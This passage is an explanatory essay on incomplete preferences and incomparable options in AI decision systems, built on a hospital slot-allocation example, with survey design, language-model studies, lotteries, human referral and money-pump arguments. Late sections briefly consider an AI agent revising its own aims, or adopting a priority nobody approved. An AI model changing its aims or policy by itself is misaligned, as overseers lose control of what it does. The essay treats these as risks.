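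Those percentages are well above chance, since someone who answered at random 20 times would give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time. People also disagreed with one another more than with themselves. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain more years of life and had more elderly dependants, while the second had waited longer and would be able to work more. Participants chose the first patient in 63% of all answers, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Most participants apparently had a view about this pair, though not a completely firm one.

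People wavered more on choices they found difficult. Benavoli and colleagues' varying weights would produce this pattern, but a Bradley-Terry model also predicts more wavering when two scores are close. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing pairs with the same small overall gap, some with a conflict between values and some without. Varying weights would cause wavering only in the pairs with a conflict.

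Flanigan and Si looked for signs of this hesitation in 20 interviews from earlier research, in which each participant talked through three choices about who should get a kidney. The signs were hedging, self-correction, long back-and-forth reasoning, discomfort and explicit statements of difficulty. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of their three choices. One participant, choosing between ten more years for someone with a dependant and twenty for someone without, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

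That remark is good evidence of conflict, but the count of 18 is weaker evidence. The coding scheme included phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they have a mild preference. Twelve of the 20 participants showed signs of indecision in at most one choice, so most participants apparently found most choices manageable. This fits a partial ordering that leaves some pairs unranked, but does not support one that leaves almost all pairs unranked.

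### Why language models avoid the coin but say "it depends"

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, offered the same coin flip to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Gemini. The models rarely took it. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which took it most, did so much less often than people. The models' answers also varied less than people's when no coin was offered. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time.

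Part of the reason may be that some models follow something close to a strict order of priority among values, which leaves no options incomparable. In a separate test with eight patient profiles, two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the patient who drank less.

Dickerson and colleagues also tried replacing the coin with four other answers: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the four answers let the models say that each patient has the stronger claim in a different respect, which would have been closest to incomparability.

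The researchers then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 human answers, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more answers from each person. None of the models had expressed indecision before this training. All four did afterwards, but often in different cases from the people. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

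These figures make the models look worse than they are, because the models were predicting individual answers without knowing who was answering. Suppose that, for every pair, 30% of people would choose to flip a coin. A model that chose to flip at the same rate would still disagree with the individual on 70% of the pairs where it flipped, and would miss 70% of the pairs where the individual flipped. A fairer test would be whether models flip more often on the kinds of pairs where more people do. The best trained language model predicted 65.8% of answers correctly, compared with 66.6% for a small neural network trained only on these data, so the limit may be how predictable the answers are rather than the language models.

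A different test produced almost the opposite result. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, from a set of 16. A model could pick one value, or answer that the two were equal, that it depended, or that it could not decide. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral in one of these ways. The rates varied more when the researchers gave the models 3,000 concrete dilemmas with similar answer options. Some Mistral models were neutral almost every time, while Llama models mostly picked an action.

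Gemma-3-4B was tested in both studies. It answered "equal" about 70% of the time in the values study, but never gave an indecisive answer in the kidney study before the extra training. Differences between the models therefore can't fully explain the contrast between the studies. The tasks and answer formats also differed in several ways that could explain it.

- **What the question compares.** "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness in general, even for someone who could rank every concrete case. It shows that the question lacks context, not that two options are incomparable.
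- **What the neutral answer does.** Flipping a coin decides who gets the kidney. Replying "depends" or "equal" describes the dilemma and leaves it unresolved.
- **How many neutral answers there are.** The kidney test offered one neutral answer out of three, and the values study offered two out of four.

Earlier studies confirm that a question's format affects how models answer. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas and compared two questions: which of two actions to choose, and whether the first action was better than the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer 96% of the time when only the order of the actions changed, but 83% of the time when the question changed too. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of actions offered. GPT-4o rarely chose an action that reflected the value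 of sanctity when it had several options, but agreed with such actions comparatively often when asked about them one at a time.

Researchers could give the same models both tasks with both sets of answers to find out which difference matters most. Until someone does, neither the low rate of coin flips nor the high rate of neutral answers reliably measures how often a model finds options incomparable.

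### Do language models have complete preferences?

Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Mazeika and others, also based on models' stated preferences, that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow larger. Coherent answers are informative, but answers to forced-choice questions can't show that a model's preferences are complete. For example, if the hospital always settled its unranked pair by comparing equally weighted totals, its forced answers would fit a single scale perfectly.

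Neutral answers can help separate firm priorities from weak ones. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the 16 values with the priorities implied by its forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the general questions. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many of their correlations fell to around zero or below. The method ignores neutral answers, so these rankings came from the few remaining choices. A researcher who wants to study incomplete preferences should analyse the neutral answers rather than force the remaining choices into a complete ranking.

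A language model may also misread a partial ordering it is given. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026; a different Wang from the one discussed above), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists did not always settle. When the lists formed a partial ordering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rank pairs that the lists did not settle. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B made the opposite mistake, calling pairs incomparable when a chain of stated preferences ranked them. When comparing bundles of items, all four models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even against a much larger bundle.

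Offering an explicit "not enough information" answer made Gemini better at spotting when the lists left a question open, but it also led Claude to choose that answer when the lists settled it. Newer models may do better, and it makes sense to run the same test on any model before using it. But there is little reason to depend on a language model for this step, because ordinary software can store the ordering and check exactly whether a chain of preferences connects two options.

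### Can respondents tell conflict from a tie?

Wang objects that respondents can't reliably tell "incomparable" from indifference, even if a survey offers it as an answer. The kidney studies give this objection some support, since people chose the coin for several reasons and often leaned one way. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, one general "undecided" answer worked almost as well as two separate ones, which suggests that the distinction matters little for learning weights. But the simulated people never misreported their state, so the simulations don't show how well real people would do.

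The distinction still matters if the hospital wants a committee to discuss conflicting claims but not equal ones. The hospital can then infer the difference from further comparisons, without asking respondents to classify their own indecision. The small improvement test is the obvious method, but one improvement is not enough if people overlook small differences.

Suppose a doctor judges every candidate on one scale and reports a preference only when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. This doctor could prefer A+ to A and still be undecided between B and each of them, because B might lie halfway between the two. Adding a second improvement to the test can rule out this explanation. Let A₈, A₉ and A₁₀ be versions of A with benefit scores of 8, 9 and 10. If the doctor clearly prefers A₁₀ to A₉ and A₉ to A₈, then on a single scale A₁₀ is more than two thresholds above A₈, so B can't be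 within one threshold of both. If the doctor is still undecided between B and each of the three versions, a single scale with a fixed threshold can't explain the answers.

A doctor who accepts any weight on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6 would answer this way, because even a benefit score of 10 does not put A above B at every weight in that range. The survey should repeat each comparison at least once, since Boerstler and colleagues found that people sometimes change their answers. The test can't rule out ignorance or vagueness, but it answers most of Wang's objection, because respondents only have to say whether they can rank each pair.

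### Wording the question and the answers

Survey designers should ask for a judgement before a decision. "Whose claim to the slot is stronger?" is a better opening question than "Who should get the slot?", because someone must get the slot even if neither claim is stronger. Three answers are enough: "A's", "B's" and "I can't say that either is stronger". "Flip a coin" is a poor label for the third, since it describes a way of deciding and may put off people who dislike lotteries. "It depends" is also a poor label unless respondents are also asked what it depends on.

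Anyone who gives the third answer should then see a short list of reasons.

| Reason offered | What the survey should do next |
|---|---|
| "The two claims are about equal." | Improve one candidate twice and repeat the comparison |
| "Each claim is stronger in a different way." | Ask which ways, then run the same test |
| "I need to know something else." | Ask what, supply the fact if possible and repeat the question |
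| "I don't want to be the one to decide." | Record this separately, since it says nothing about the claims |

Asking for a reason also discourages respondents from choosing the third answer just to save effort. The survey should include a few pairs in which one candidate dominates, such as A and D. A respondent who can't rank those is probably not paying attention or has misunderstood the scores. The survey should also repeat some pairs with the candidates in the opposite order. When the respondent is a language model, researchers should also vary the wording and the number of answer choices, and report how much the rate of undecided answers changes.

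If the hospital also needs to know what people would do under pressure, it can ask, "If you had to choose now, whom would you treat?" The answer is useful because people who would rather not choose may still lean one way. The database should store this answer separately from the first, so that a reluctant choice does not later count as a judgement that one patient had the stronger claim.

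## What to do when no option is best

With weights on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6, the hospital's partial ordering rules out candidates C and D and leaves A and B. It doesn't rank A against B, and the slot is still open. Eckersley lists six possible responses: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search harder for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or, for very capable agents, do research to break the tie. Eckersley thinks none of them is ideal but some will be workable in a given domain. Another response, not on the list, is to apply a secondary criterion such as waiting time.

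### Why it is reasonable to choose a maximal option

Sen used the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves to death between two haystacks. In the usual version the haystacks are equally good, but Sen was more interested in a donkey that cannot rank them. Neither haystack is then best, because neither is at least as good as the other, and a donkey that insists on a best option starves. But each haystack is better than starving and is maximal, meaning that no available option is better than it, so the donkey can reasonably eat from either.

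The same reasoning allows the hospital to treat either A or B, even though neither's claim is at least as strong as the other's. A standard can't be a reason to refuse every available option if none of them can meet it. Requiring the stronger or an equal claim would rule out treating A and treating B, and leaving the slot empty is worse than either.

The way a system chooses among maximal options needs its own justification, because a choice can be maximal and still be unacceptable. A hospital that always picked the richer of two maximal candidates would never pick a candidate that another one beats, but it would still be treating people unfairly.

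Decisions with no best option should not come up too often. Akshath Jitendranath's 2024 policy brief *Hard Choices* points out that most situations have a best option. If a system finds none in most of its decisions, its designers should first check whether the ordering leaves too many pairs of options unranked.

### Doing nothing

Doing nothing has consequences, so it belongs in the ordering with the other options. Leaving the slot empty benefits nobody and meets no urgent need, so it scores 0 on both values and every candidate dominates it. Waiting makes more sense for a stable patient choosing between two irreversible operations, because a week's delay may do little harm and keeps both operations available.

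Waiting requires a safe default, which some systems don't have. A car that stops deciding at 100 km/h, for example, keeps moving. Eckersley acknowledges that a system can violate an ethical principle through inaction as well as action.

Delay can also settle a choice badly. Suppose A's expected benefit falls by half a point a day while B's stays the same. After one day, A scores 7.5 for benefit, and B is better at every weight in the range, but only because the delay harmed A. Other signs that waiting has failed are slots that expire unused and a growing queue of undecided cases. The hospital can see these signs only if it records each delay and what followed as carefully as it records each decision.

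### Asking a person

Asking a person works if someone has the time, information and authority to decide. The time needed depends heavily on the number of decisions. Suppose a hospital makes 200 allocation decisions a day and 5% of them have no best option. A doctor then has to decide ten cases a day, which takes two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. If a car's planning software chooses a trajectory ten times a second and 5% of those choices have no best option, it would have to consult the driver 1,800 times an hour.

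Spizzirri objects that referring each decision to a person does not scale, which is true for the car but not for the hospital. Wang likewise thinks handing every hard choice to a driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and create severe safety hazards.

A referral also fails if the person just approves whatever the system seems to recommend, a tendency called automation bias. A system that has no recommendation should not appear to make one, but even listing A above B may influence a tired doctor. The hospital can test for this by randomising the order and counting how often doctors pick the first-listed candidate. If the order makes no difference, they should pick it about half the time, and 70 times out of 100 would be very unlikely by chance. Decisions that take only a few seconds are another warning sign.

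### Looking for a better option

The hospital might not have to choose between A and B. Suppose it could treat B now and transfer A to a neighbouring hospital tomorrow, which would lower A's benefit and urgency scores by one point each. Counting both patients, this plan scores 12 for benefit and 11 for urgency. Treating only A scores 8 and 4, and treating only B scores 5 and 8. The plan scores higher than either option on both measures, so the hospital can choose it without deciding how many points of urgency a point of benefit is worth.

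*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) formalizes this idea. An agent splits an act into more specific versions and evaluates each one on every value. A version resolves the dilemma if it Pareto-dominates all the alternatives. The paper proves that this happens with positive probability, provided that the agent's uncertainty allows for such a version. The theorem depends heavily on this condition, which assumes that a dominating version may exist. The result also does not show that a search is worth the time, because a positive probability can be tiny.

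Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two alternatives to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options ignored. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the added alternatives about 60% of the time.

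That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone picking at random among the four options would choose an added one 50% of the time. The excess over 50% came entirely from compromises, which people chose in 35% to 38% of cases, depending on who had written them. People chose the reframed options in about 25% of cases, the rate expected by chance. Neither kind was popular in the advice dilemmas about safety and security, which are closer to the hospital's problem.

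Language models can help with the search for alternatives. Choi and colleagues found that evaluators generally preferred alternatives written by three language models to those written by people. The models' ideas were better structured but tended to be less practical, so they have to be checked by someone who knows the local situation, such as whether the neighbouring hospital has a bed.

A model that suggests alternatives should probably not also judge them. On average, the 15 models in the study chose an added alternative 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had. People chose it 60% and 62% of the time, respectively. The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not have caused the models' gap, but its size is a good reason for caution.

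A search for new options needs time and some freedom to change the plan. It fails if it keeps producing options nobody can carry out, or if the original options expire while it continues.

### Investigating further

Another possibility is to learn more about the existing options. As with the medical tests considered earlier, this helps only if some possible finding would change the ordering.

The hospital can also try to narrow its range of weights by consulting patients and clinicians, but this takes weeks, so it works better for setting policy for future cases than for deciding a current one.

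Before the system orders a test, it should set a deadline and specify the result that would settle the decision. Otherwise, testing becomes a way to avoid acting while appearing responsible. A long run of tests that never change a decision is a sign of this.

### Using a secondary criterion

A fixed secondary criterion is quick and easy to apply. Suppose the hospital uses its weight range first and compares any unranked pair by equally weighted totals. It would then rank the candidates B, A, C, D. Every pair now has a winner, so the hospital again has a total ordering to use when deciding what to do.

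The record should state that A and B were incomparable and that B got the slot under the equal-weights rule. An auditor can then count how many cases the rule decided, and the hospital can change the rule without changing its judgements about patients.

Some criteria need more care. Suppose the hospital compares unranked pairs by waiting time, and A has waited longest, followed by B and then A+. As before, A+ is the same as A except for a slightly higher benefit score.

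| Pair | What decides it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ has the stronger claim | A+ |
| A and B | A has waited longer | A |
| B and A+ | B has waited longer | B |

Each candidate loses to another, so the pairwise comparisons form a cycle. Equal weights avoid this because they never contradict a ranking that the weight range has already settled. If the hospital uses waiting time, it should first remove every candidate beaten under the weight range and only then compare waiting times. That leaves A+ and B, and B gets the slot. Even then, the result depends on who else is waiting, since A would have beaten B if A+ had not applied.

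Wang's example of liver transplants shows how people can make the hard choice in advance. Researchers used historical US data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies. One ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Each policy's settings fix the trade-off, so it can rank patients automatically whenever a liver arrives. The researchers compared the policies on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They ruled out the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers, whose single decision can then govern thousands of allocations.

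A secondary criterion, however, favours the same kind of person every time. If 100 pairs of patients just like A and B arrived over a year, equal weights would give all 100 slots to the more urgent patient in each pair. If decisions heavily favour one kind of patient in cases that the hospital calls incomparable, that is a sign that the criterion needs review.

If the system treats the options as equal, it still needs a way to break the tie. Treating them as equal is harmless for a trivial choice that nobody will refer to again. Storing the tie as a judgement is dangerous, because very small improvements would then decide cases between very different patients.

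### Choosing at random

A lottery avoids the one-sided pattern. In the 100 pairs like A and B, a fair coin would give about 50 slots to each kind of patient. It also gives each person a real chance, which matters if neither has the stronger claim. Eckersley similarly argues that a system that picks at random from reasonably well-supported actions will sometimes violate an ethical principle, but won't systematically put some objectives ahead of others. Wang adds that randomising is fast and takes few resources.

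This argument from fairness applies when people compete for something they cannot share. It does not apply if A and B are two treatments for the same patient, because nobody gains a fair chance from the draw. It is also harder to apply when the options would help different numbers of people, as in the philosopher John Taurek's proposal to toss a coin between saving one person and saving five.

A hospital that uses a lottery also needs to justify the odds. B has the higher total at 86% of the weights in the range, so the hospital could give B an 86% chance of winning, or it could give both candidates 50%. Equal odds fit the judgement that neither claim is stronger. Unequal odds reflect how much of the range favours B, but they assume that every weight in the range is equally important.

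The main argument against lotteries concerns accountability. Wang argues that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. This matters most if the AI system itself could be accountable, which Wang notes most philosophers seem to doubt. A hospital that adopts a lottery is still accountable for who entered it, the odds and whether the draw was honest.

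If a hospital uses a lottery to choose between two patients whose claims are incomparable, it can't tell the loser why the other patient deserved to win, because no truthful explanation of that kind exists. A secondary criterion wouldn't supply one either. The more practical risk is that someone repeats the draw until a favoured patient wins. The hospital should fix the odds in advance, record every draw and let an outsider check them. Repeated draws, or results that stray far from the stated odds, show that the lottery has failed.

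Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts coin tosses when options are incomparable, uncertain or vague, but not when they are on a par. Chang objects only to a toss based solely on how the options relate to each other. There can be outside reasons for choosing arbitrarily, such as saving time, so the view could allow a lottery in an emergency. Wang rejects even this limited objection for small matters. A coin toss would be an odd way to decide whether to join a war or care for one's mother, but it seems entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona.

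### Eckersley's probability rule

Under Eckersley's probabilistic model, a system can take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, δ, and otherwise ask for supervision.

With two options, if the likelier one has probability *p* of being better, its lead is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The system therefore acts alone only if:

*p* ≥ (1 + δ)/2

A margin of 0.2 requires a probability of at least 60%, and a margin of 0.9 requires 95%. A larger margin also sends more decisions to a person. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.2 would send 20% of decisions to a person. Real probabilities won't be spread evenly, but a hospital could use past cases to find a margin that sends its staff no more decisions than they can handle.

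One of the rule's two weaknesses is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose action X has an 80% chance of being slightly better than Y and a 20% chance of being disastrously worse. X leads by 0.6, so a system that requires a margin of 0.5 would choose it. Designers can reduce this risk by first ruling out actions that could be disastrous, or by requiring a larger margin when the stakes are high.

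The other weakness is that the model cannot represent incomparability. The probabilities that A is better and that B is better always add up to 1, leaving no probability that neither is better. If the hospital used the shares of its weight range as probabilities, B would lead by 86% to 14%, and the system would treat B without asking anyone.

Eckersley considers probabilities more flexible because a partial ordering leaves an agent "torn and unable to act". This is too pessimistic, since Sen shows that an agent may choose any maximal option. The probability rule is still useful for uncertainty about facts. The hospital could use it to decide whether A's medical prospects are clear enough, and use its range of weights to decide whether the claims conflict.

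### Chang's proposal for AI design

Chang thinks people should settle hard choices through a kind of decision that machines cannot make for them. The proposal changes what a system evaluates, how broadly it applies and what it does when options are on a par.

According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued in a February 2025 talk that developers too often replace a value with something easier to measure. A hiring system might look for CVs that resemble those of current employees, and so mark down good applicants from other backgrounds. Chang argued that a system should instead work mostly with judgements about the values themselves.

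Chang also recommends "small AI", with a separate system for each kind of value problem rather than for each practical task. Deciding which patient gets a slot and choosing a treatment for one patient would probably need different systems, because fairness between people matters only in the first decision. Two wards that allocate slots on the same grounds could share a system.

Such a system would have four possible answers when comparing two options, the fourth being that the choice is hard. In that case it would stop and present the choice to a person, who could either commit or drift. To *commit* is to put oneself behind some feature of an option, which Chang thinks makes the option more valuable. To *drift* is to choose an option intentionally without committing to it. For example, someone can drift into a relationship with Harry without making a commitment that would make him a better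 partner than Tom or Dick.

Commitments are also meant to affect later decisions. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a hiring system that flags a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee clarifies which values matter most, and its answer helps shape both the outcome and the algorithm.

The hospital's weight range can illustrate this. Suppose the committee commits to urgency when it chooses B over A. The system could lower the top of the range from 0.6 to 0.57, just enough to put B ahead. A+ would still lead B at weights above 0.556, so the system would flag a choice between A+ and B. If the committee only drifted towards B, the range would stay the same, and the system would also flag the next pair like A and B.

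Chang argues that a machine can't skip this step by predicting what people would commit to. If nobody has made the commitment, the machine's values no longer match theirs. In the hospital, a system that predicted a commitment to urgency and lowered the range by itself would start turning away patients like A under a policy that nobody had adopted.

*Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, draws an analogy with parents who choose their child's career and spouse. The choices may be good, but the child loses the chance to shape their own life. This is persuasive for personal decisions, but it is less clear that a committee's commitment can strengthen a stranger's claim to treatment. The better reason for requiring a real decision in a hospital is that somebody has then approved the policy and can answer for it. That reason holds even if commitments create no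 value.

### What the Parity Model project has produced

Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a project at Oxford to build systems of this kind. *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, an article by Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, lists it among 20 projects that received seed grants of up to £200,000. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, provided the money through a Systemic AI Safety grant. The team includes engineers, a researcher from Google DeepMind and the logician Kit Fine.

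The Faculty of Law describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models. One part concerns recruitment. In another, the team is prototyping an app in which people enter a choice they face. The app identifies whether the choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and prompts them for commitments that could resolve it.

These accounts describe tools under development, and neither they nor the Cherwell interview reports test results, so the proposal's practical value is still unknown. A useful test would check whether the system flags the choices people find hard after careful thought, and how often it interrupts them over easy ones.

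### Objections to relying on commitment

Like any system that asks a person, Chang's proposal is hard to use when decisions must be made quickly or in large numbers. Chang told Cherwell that the fix would be expensive but necessary. Automation bias is a particular problem because committing to an option takes more effort than approving one. A doctor who clicks on the first name has at best drifted into a choice, not committed to it. If the system treats that click as a commitment and narrows its weight range, the careless choice will affect many later patients. The system should therefore ask separately whether the doctor means the decision to guide future cases.

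It is also unclear whose commitment should count. A person choosing a career can commit for themselves, but a hospital committee commits on behalf of patients who may disagree with it. Two hospitals could start with the same range and face the same first case, yet one could then favour urgent patients and the other those with more to gain, because they made different commitments. The order of cases also matters, because an early commitment can stop the system from flagging later choices. Publishing each commitment, giving it an expiry date and letting patients challenge it would make this influence more legitimate.

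Wang's more basic objection is that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without requiring it to recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI must recognise them. Part of the answer is Wang's own observation that AI systems often have broader tasks and less direct supervision than older software.

### Could a machine settle a hard choice itself?

Wang's Resolution Problem concerns whether an AI agent could do what Chang reserves for people. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means forming a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. Tossing a coin or applying a fixed formula selects an option without resolving the choice. Wang's example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Unlike a coin toss, deciding to fight by reconsidering what mattered most to him would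 change who he was.

Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their aims in this way. Some systems can adjust their own reward models, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes. Wang offers this as a reading of current expert knowledge, not as a proof.

The claim is more convincing about independence than about ability. A language-model agent can write itself an instruction to put urgency first and then follow it in later cases, which looks like a change in its working aims. Its training shaped how it reached that decision, but upbringing and culture shape human deliberation too. Wang replies that people, unlike these systems, don't usually revise their aims under a designer's authority. That difference matters only if resolving a conflict between values requires freedom from such authority, rather than just the ability to reconsider one's priorities.

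Even if machines could resolve hard choices, letting them do so would be risky. An agent that can change its aims may change them in ways that people don't want. Limiting it to small revisions would help, but Wang thinks the boundary might be very hard to draw. Changing aims would also make decisions harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves, even if machines could make them.

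The case in favour starts from situations where people are too slow to decide and a random choice seems inappropriate. Wang suggests that if AI agents could be accountable for such choices, they would have to resolve them rather than pick arbitrarily. Wang sets out the possible gains and risks for others to weigh, without reaching a verdict.

At present, there is only a weak case for letting a machine choose its own secondary criterion when no option is best. For urgent choices, people can approve a criterion in advance, as policymakers do for transplants. Applying that criterion is as fast as letting the machine deliberate, and the people who approved it remain accountable. The machine could still suggest a better criterion, provided that it doesn't adopt the suggestion by itself.

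### Matching the response to the situation

The right response depends mainly on how much time is available and whether someone can undo a mistake. The person or body accountable for the decision should be named before the system starts work. In each case below, the system first removes any option, including inaction, that another available option beats.

| Time available | Stakes | Reversible? | Who is answerable | Response |
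|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a second | High | No | The organisation that approved the rule | Apply a secondary criterion fixed in advance, and review the cases later |
| Minutes | High | No | The professional on duty | Ask that person, with an approved criterion or lottery ready if no answer comes in time |
| Days or weeks | High | No | A named committee | Look for a better option, investigate facts that could change the ordering, then let the committee decide |
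| Enough to hold a draw | High, with people competing for one place | No | The institution that runs the draw | Hold a recorded lottery if the institution can't defend a secondary criterion |
| Long, and delay does little harm | High | Waiting is, but acting is not | Whoever can end the delay | Wait until a fixed date, then decide |
| Any | Low | Yes | The user | Pick any maximal option, and let the user change it |

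## Repeated choices and choices under risk

A system that picks any maximal option can't make a mistake by its own standards in a single choice, but it can over several. Suppose the hospital has provisionally given its slot to A, who scores 8 for benefit and 4 for urgency. In the morning, the system reviews the booking and moves the slot to B, who scores 5 and 8. In the afternoon, it moves the slot back to A, whose expected benefit has fallen to 7.8 because A's preparation was interrupted. The hospital ends up treating A with a lower expected benefit than if it had left the booking alone.

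| Candidate | Total with weight 0.4 on benefit | Total with weight 0.6 on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| B | 6.80 | 6.20 |
| A, with benefit 7.8 | 5.52 | 6.28 |

The ordering permits the first swap because A and B are incomparable. It permits the second because B and the worsened A are also incomparable: B scores higher at one end of the weight range (6.80 to 5.52) and lower at the other (6.20 to 6.28). But together the swaps replace A with a version that it dominates, because the benefit has fallen from 8 to 7.8. A series of permitted trades that ends in a loss is called a money pump.

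If only A's benefit falls, the pump soon stops, because once it drops below about 7.67, B is ahead at every weight and keeps the slot. But if each round of swaps lowers both patients' benefit by 0.2 points, the two stay incomparable and the swaps can continue. After ten rounds, A's benefit would be 6, and the system would never have made a choice that its ordering forbids.

The ordering requires neither swap. A system that tossed a fair coin at each review would make both swaps a quarter of the time. A system that used equal weights to settle unranked pairs would move the slot to B (6.5 against 6.0) and then keep it there (6.5 against 5.9). No single weight on benefit supports both swaps, since the first needs a weight of at most 0.571 and the second at least 0.588.

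### The argument that rationality demands completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that rational preferences must be complete. Several of the book's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility theory assume completeness. Gustafsson accepts that a money pump that merely permits a loss is a poor way to exploit an agent, because the agent may stop at B, which is no worse than A. The argument for completeness therefore needs a money pump that forces the loss.

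It relies on a principle of precaution: an agent should not pass up a secure option if the choices it would then be permitted to make could lead to something worse than that option but nothing better. This principle protects the hospital in the first example, because moving the slot to B could lead to the worsened A but not to anything better than A. In another series of offers, however, the same principle causes a loss. Suppose the hospital knows that it will face up to four offers and that accepting one ends the series. Urgency stays at 4 for A and 8 for B.

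| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, with benefit 7.8 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A, with benefit 7.7 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B, with benefit 5 | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B, with benefit 4.8 | A, with benefit 8 |

The hospital works backwards from the last offer.

- **Offer 4:** B at 4.8 and A at 8 are incomparable, so the hospital may choose either.
- **Offer 3:** refusing could lead to B at 4.8, which is worse than B at 5, and can't lead to anything better than B at 5. The hospital must accept.
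- **Offer 2:** the real choice is therefore between A at 7.7 and B at 5. These are incomparable, so the hospital may choose either.
- **Offer 1:** refusing could lead to A at 7.7, which is worse than A at 7.8, and can't lead to anything better than A at 7.8. The hospital must accept.

The hospital ends up with A at 7.8, although it could have kept A at 8 by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson concludes that the incomplete preferences are at fault. Nobody is likely to meet such a series, but this doesn't affect the argument, because on this view whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to face. A hospital choosing software has more reason to care how often such a series would arise.

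### Refusing anything worse than an earlier option

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can keep its incomplete preferences if it follows a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it previously turned down. In the first example, the system has turned down A at 8, so it can't accept A at 7.8 and stays with B. In the series of four offers, a system that reaches the last one has already turned down B at 5. The policy rules out B at 4.8, so the system keeps A at 8. Since it knows this from the start, it doesn't need to accept the first offer as a precaution.

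Thornley also shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that "better than" is transitive, the agent knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences if Y was excluded for being worse than X and the only option left, Z, was worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and an agent that had looked ahead would not have turned down X for two worse options.

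Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to depart from it, and grants that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this. But rationality does not seem to require it. At the fourth offer, only A at 8 and B at 4.8 remain, and neither is better. The hospital could have had B at 5 earlier but no longer can, so it is hard to see why that lost option should count against B at 4.8 now.

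*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) implies that a designer need not settle this. It argues that what matters for an artificial agent is whether it can make a plan and stick to it, which is clearly possible. This seems right for the hospital, whose programmers can write the policy into the system even if a perfectly rational person would be free to ignore it. Gustafsson's conclusion about rational people may still be true, but it doesn't imply that a partial ordering will leave the hospital worse off.

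### What the policy costs

To follow the policy, the system has to store each option it turns down, with its scores at the time. It can delete any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option, because anything worse than the deleted option is also worse than the one it keeps. The system should keep a separate record for each slot. If the hospital turned down A in January and D is the only applicant in February, a system that applied the policy across slots would reject D and leave the second slot empty.

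*Why not subagents* discusses a version of the policy called the Caprice Rule and points out that, to avoid some losses, an agent has to consider the options it will have later as well as those it has turned down. Suppose that moving the slot from A to B today would allow the hospital to move it tomorrow to A+, the version of A with a benefit of 8.2. A system that keeps the slot with A has not chosen anything worse than an option it turned down, but it has missed a plan with a better result.

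A real hospital doesn't know every offer in advance. If the system moves the slot from A to B, and B then withdraws, the only remaining choices may be A at 7.8 and an empty slot. Both are worse than A at 8, so the policy as stated forbids both. It needs an exception for cases where every remaining option is worse than something the system turned down. In those cases, the system should pick a maximal option from those that remain.

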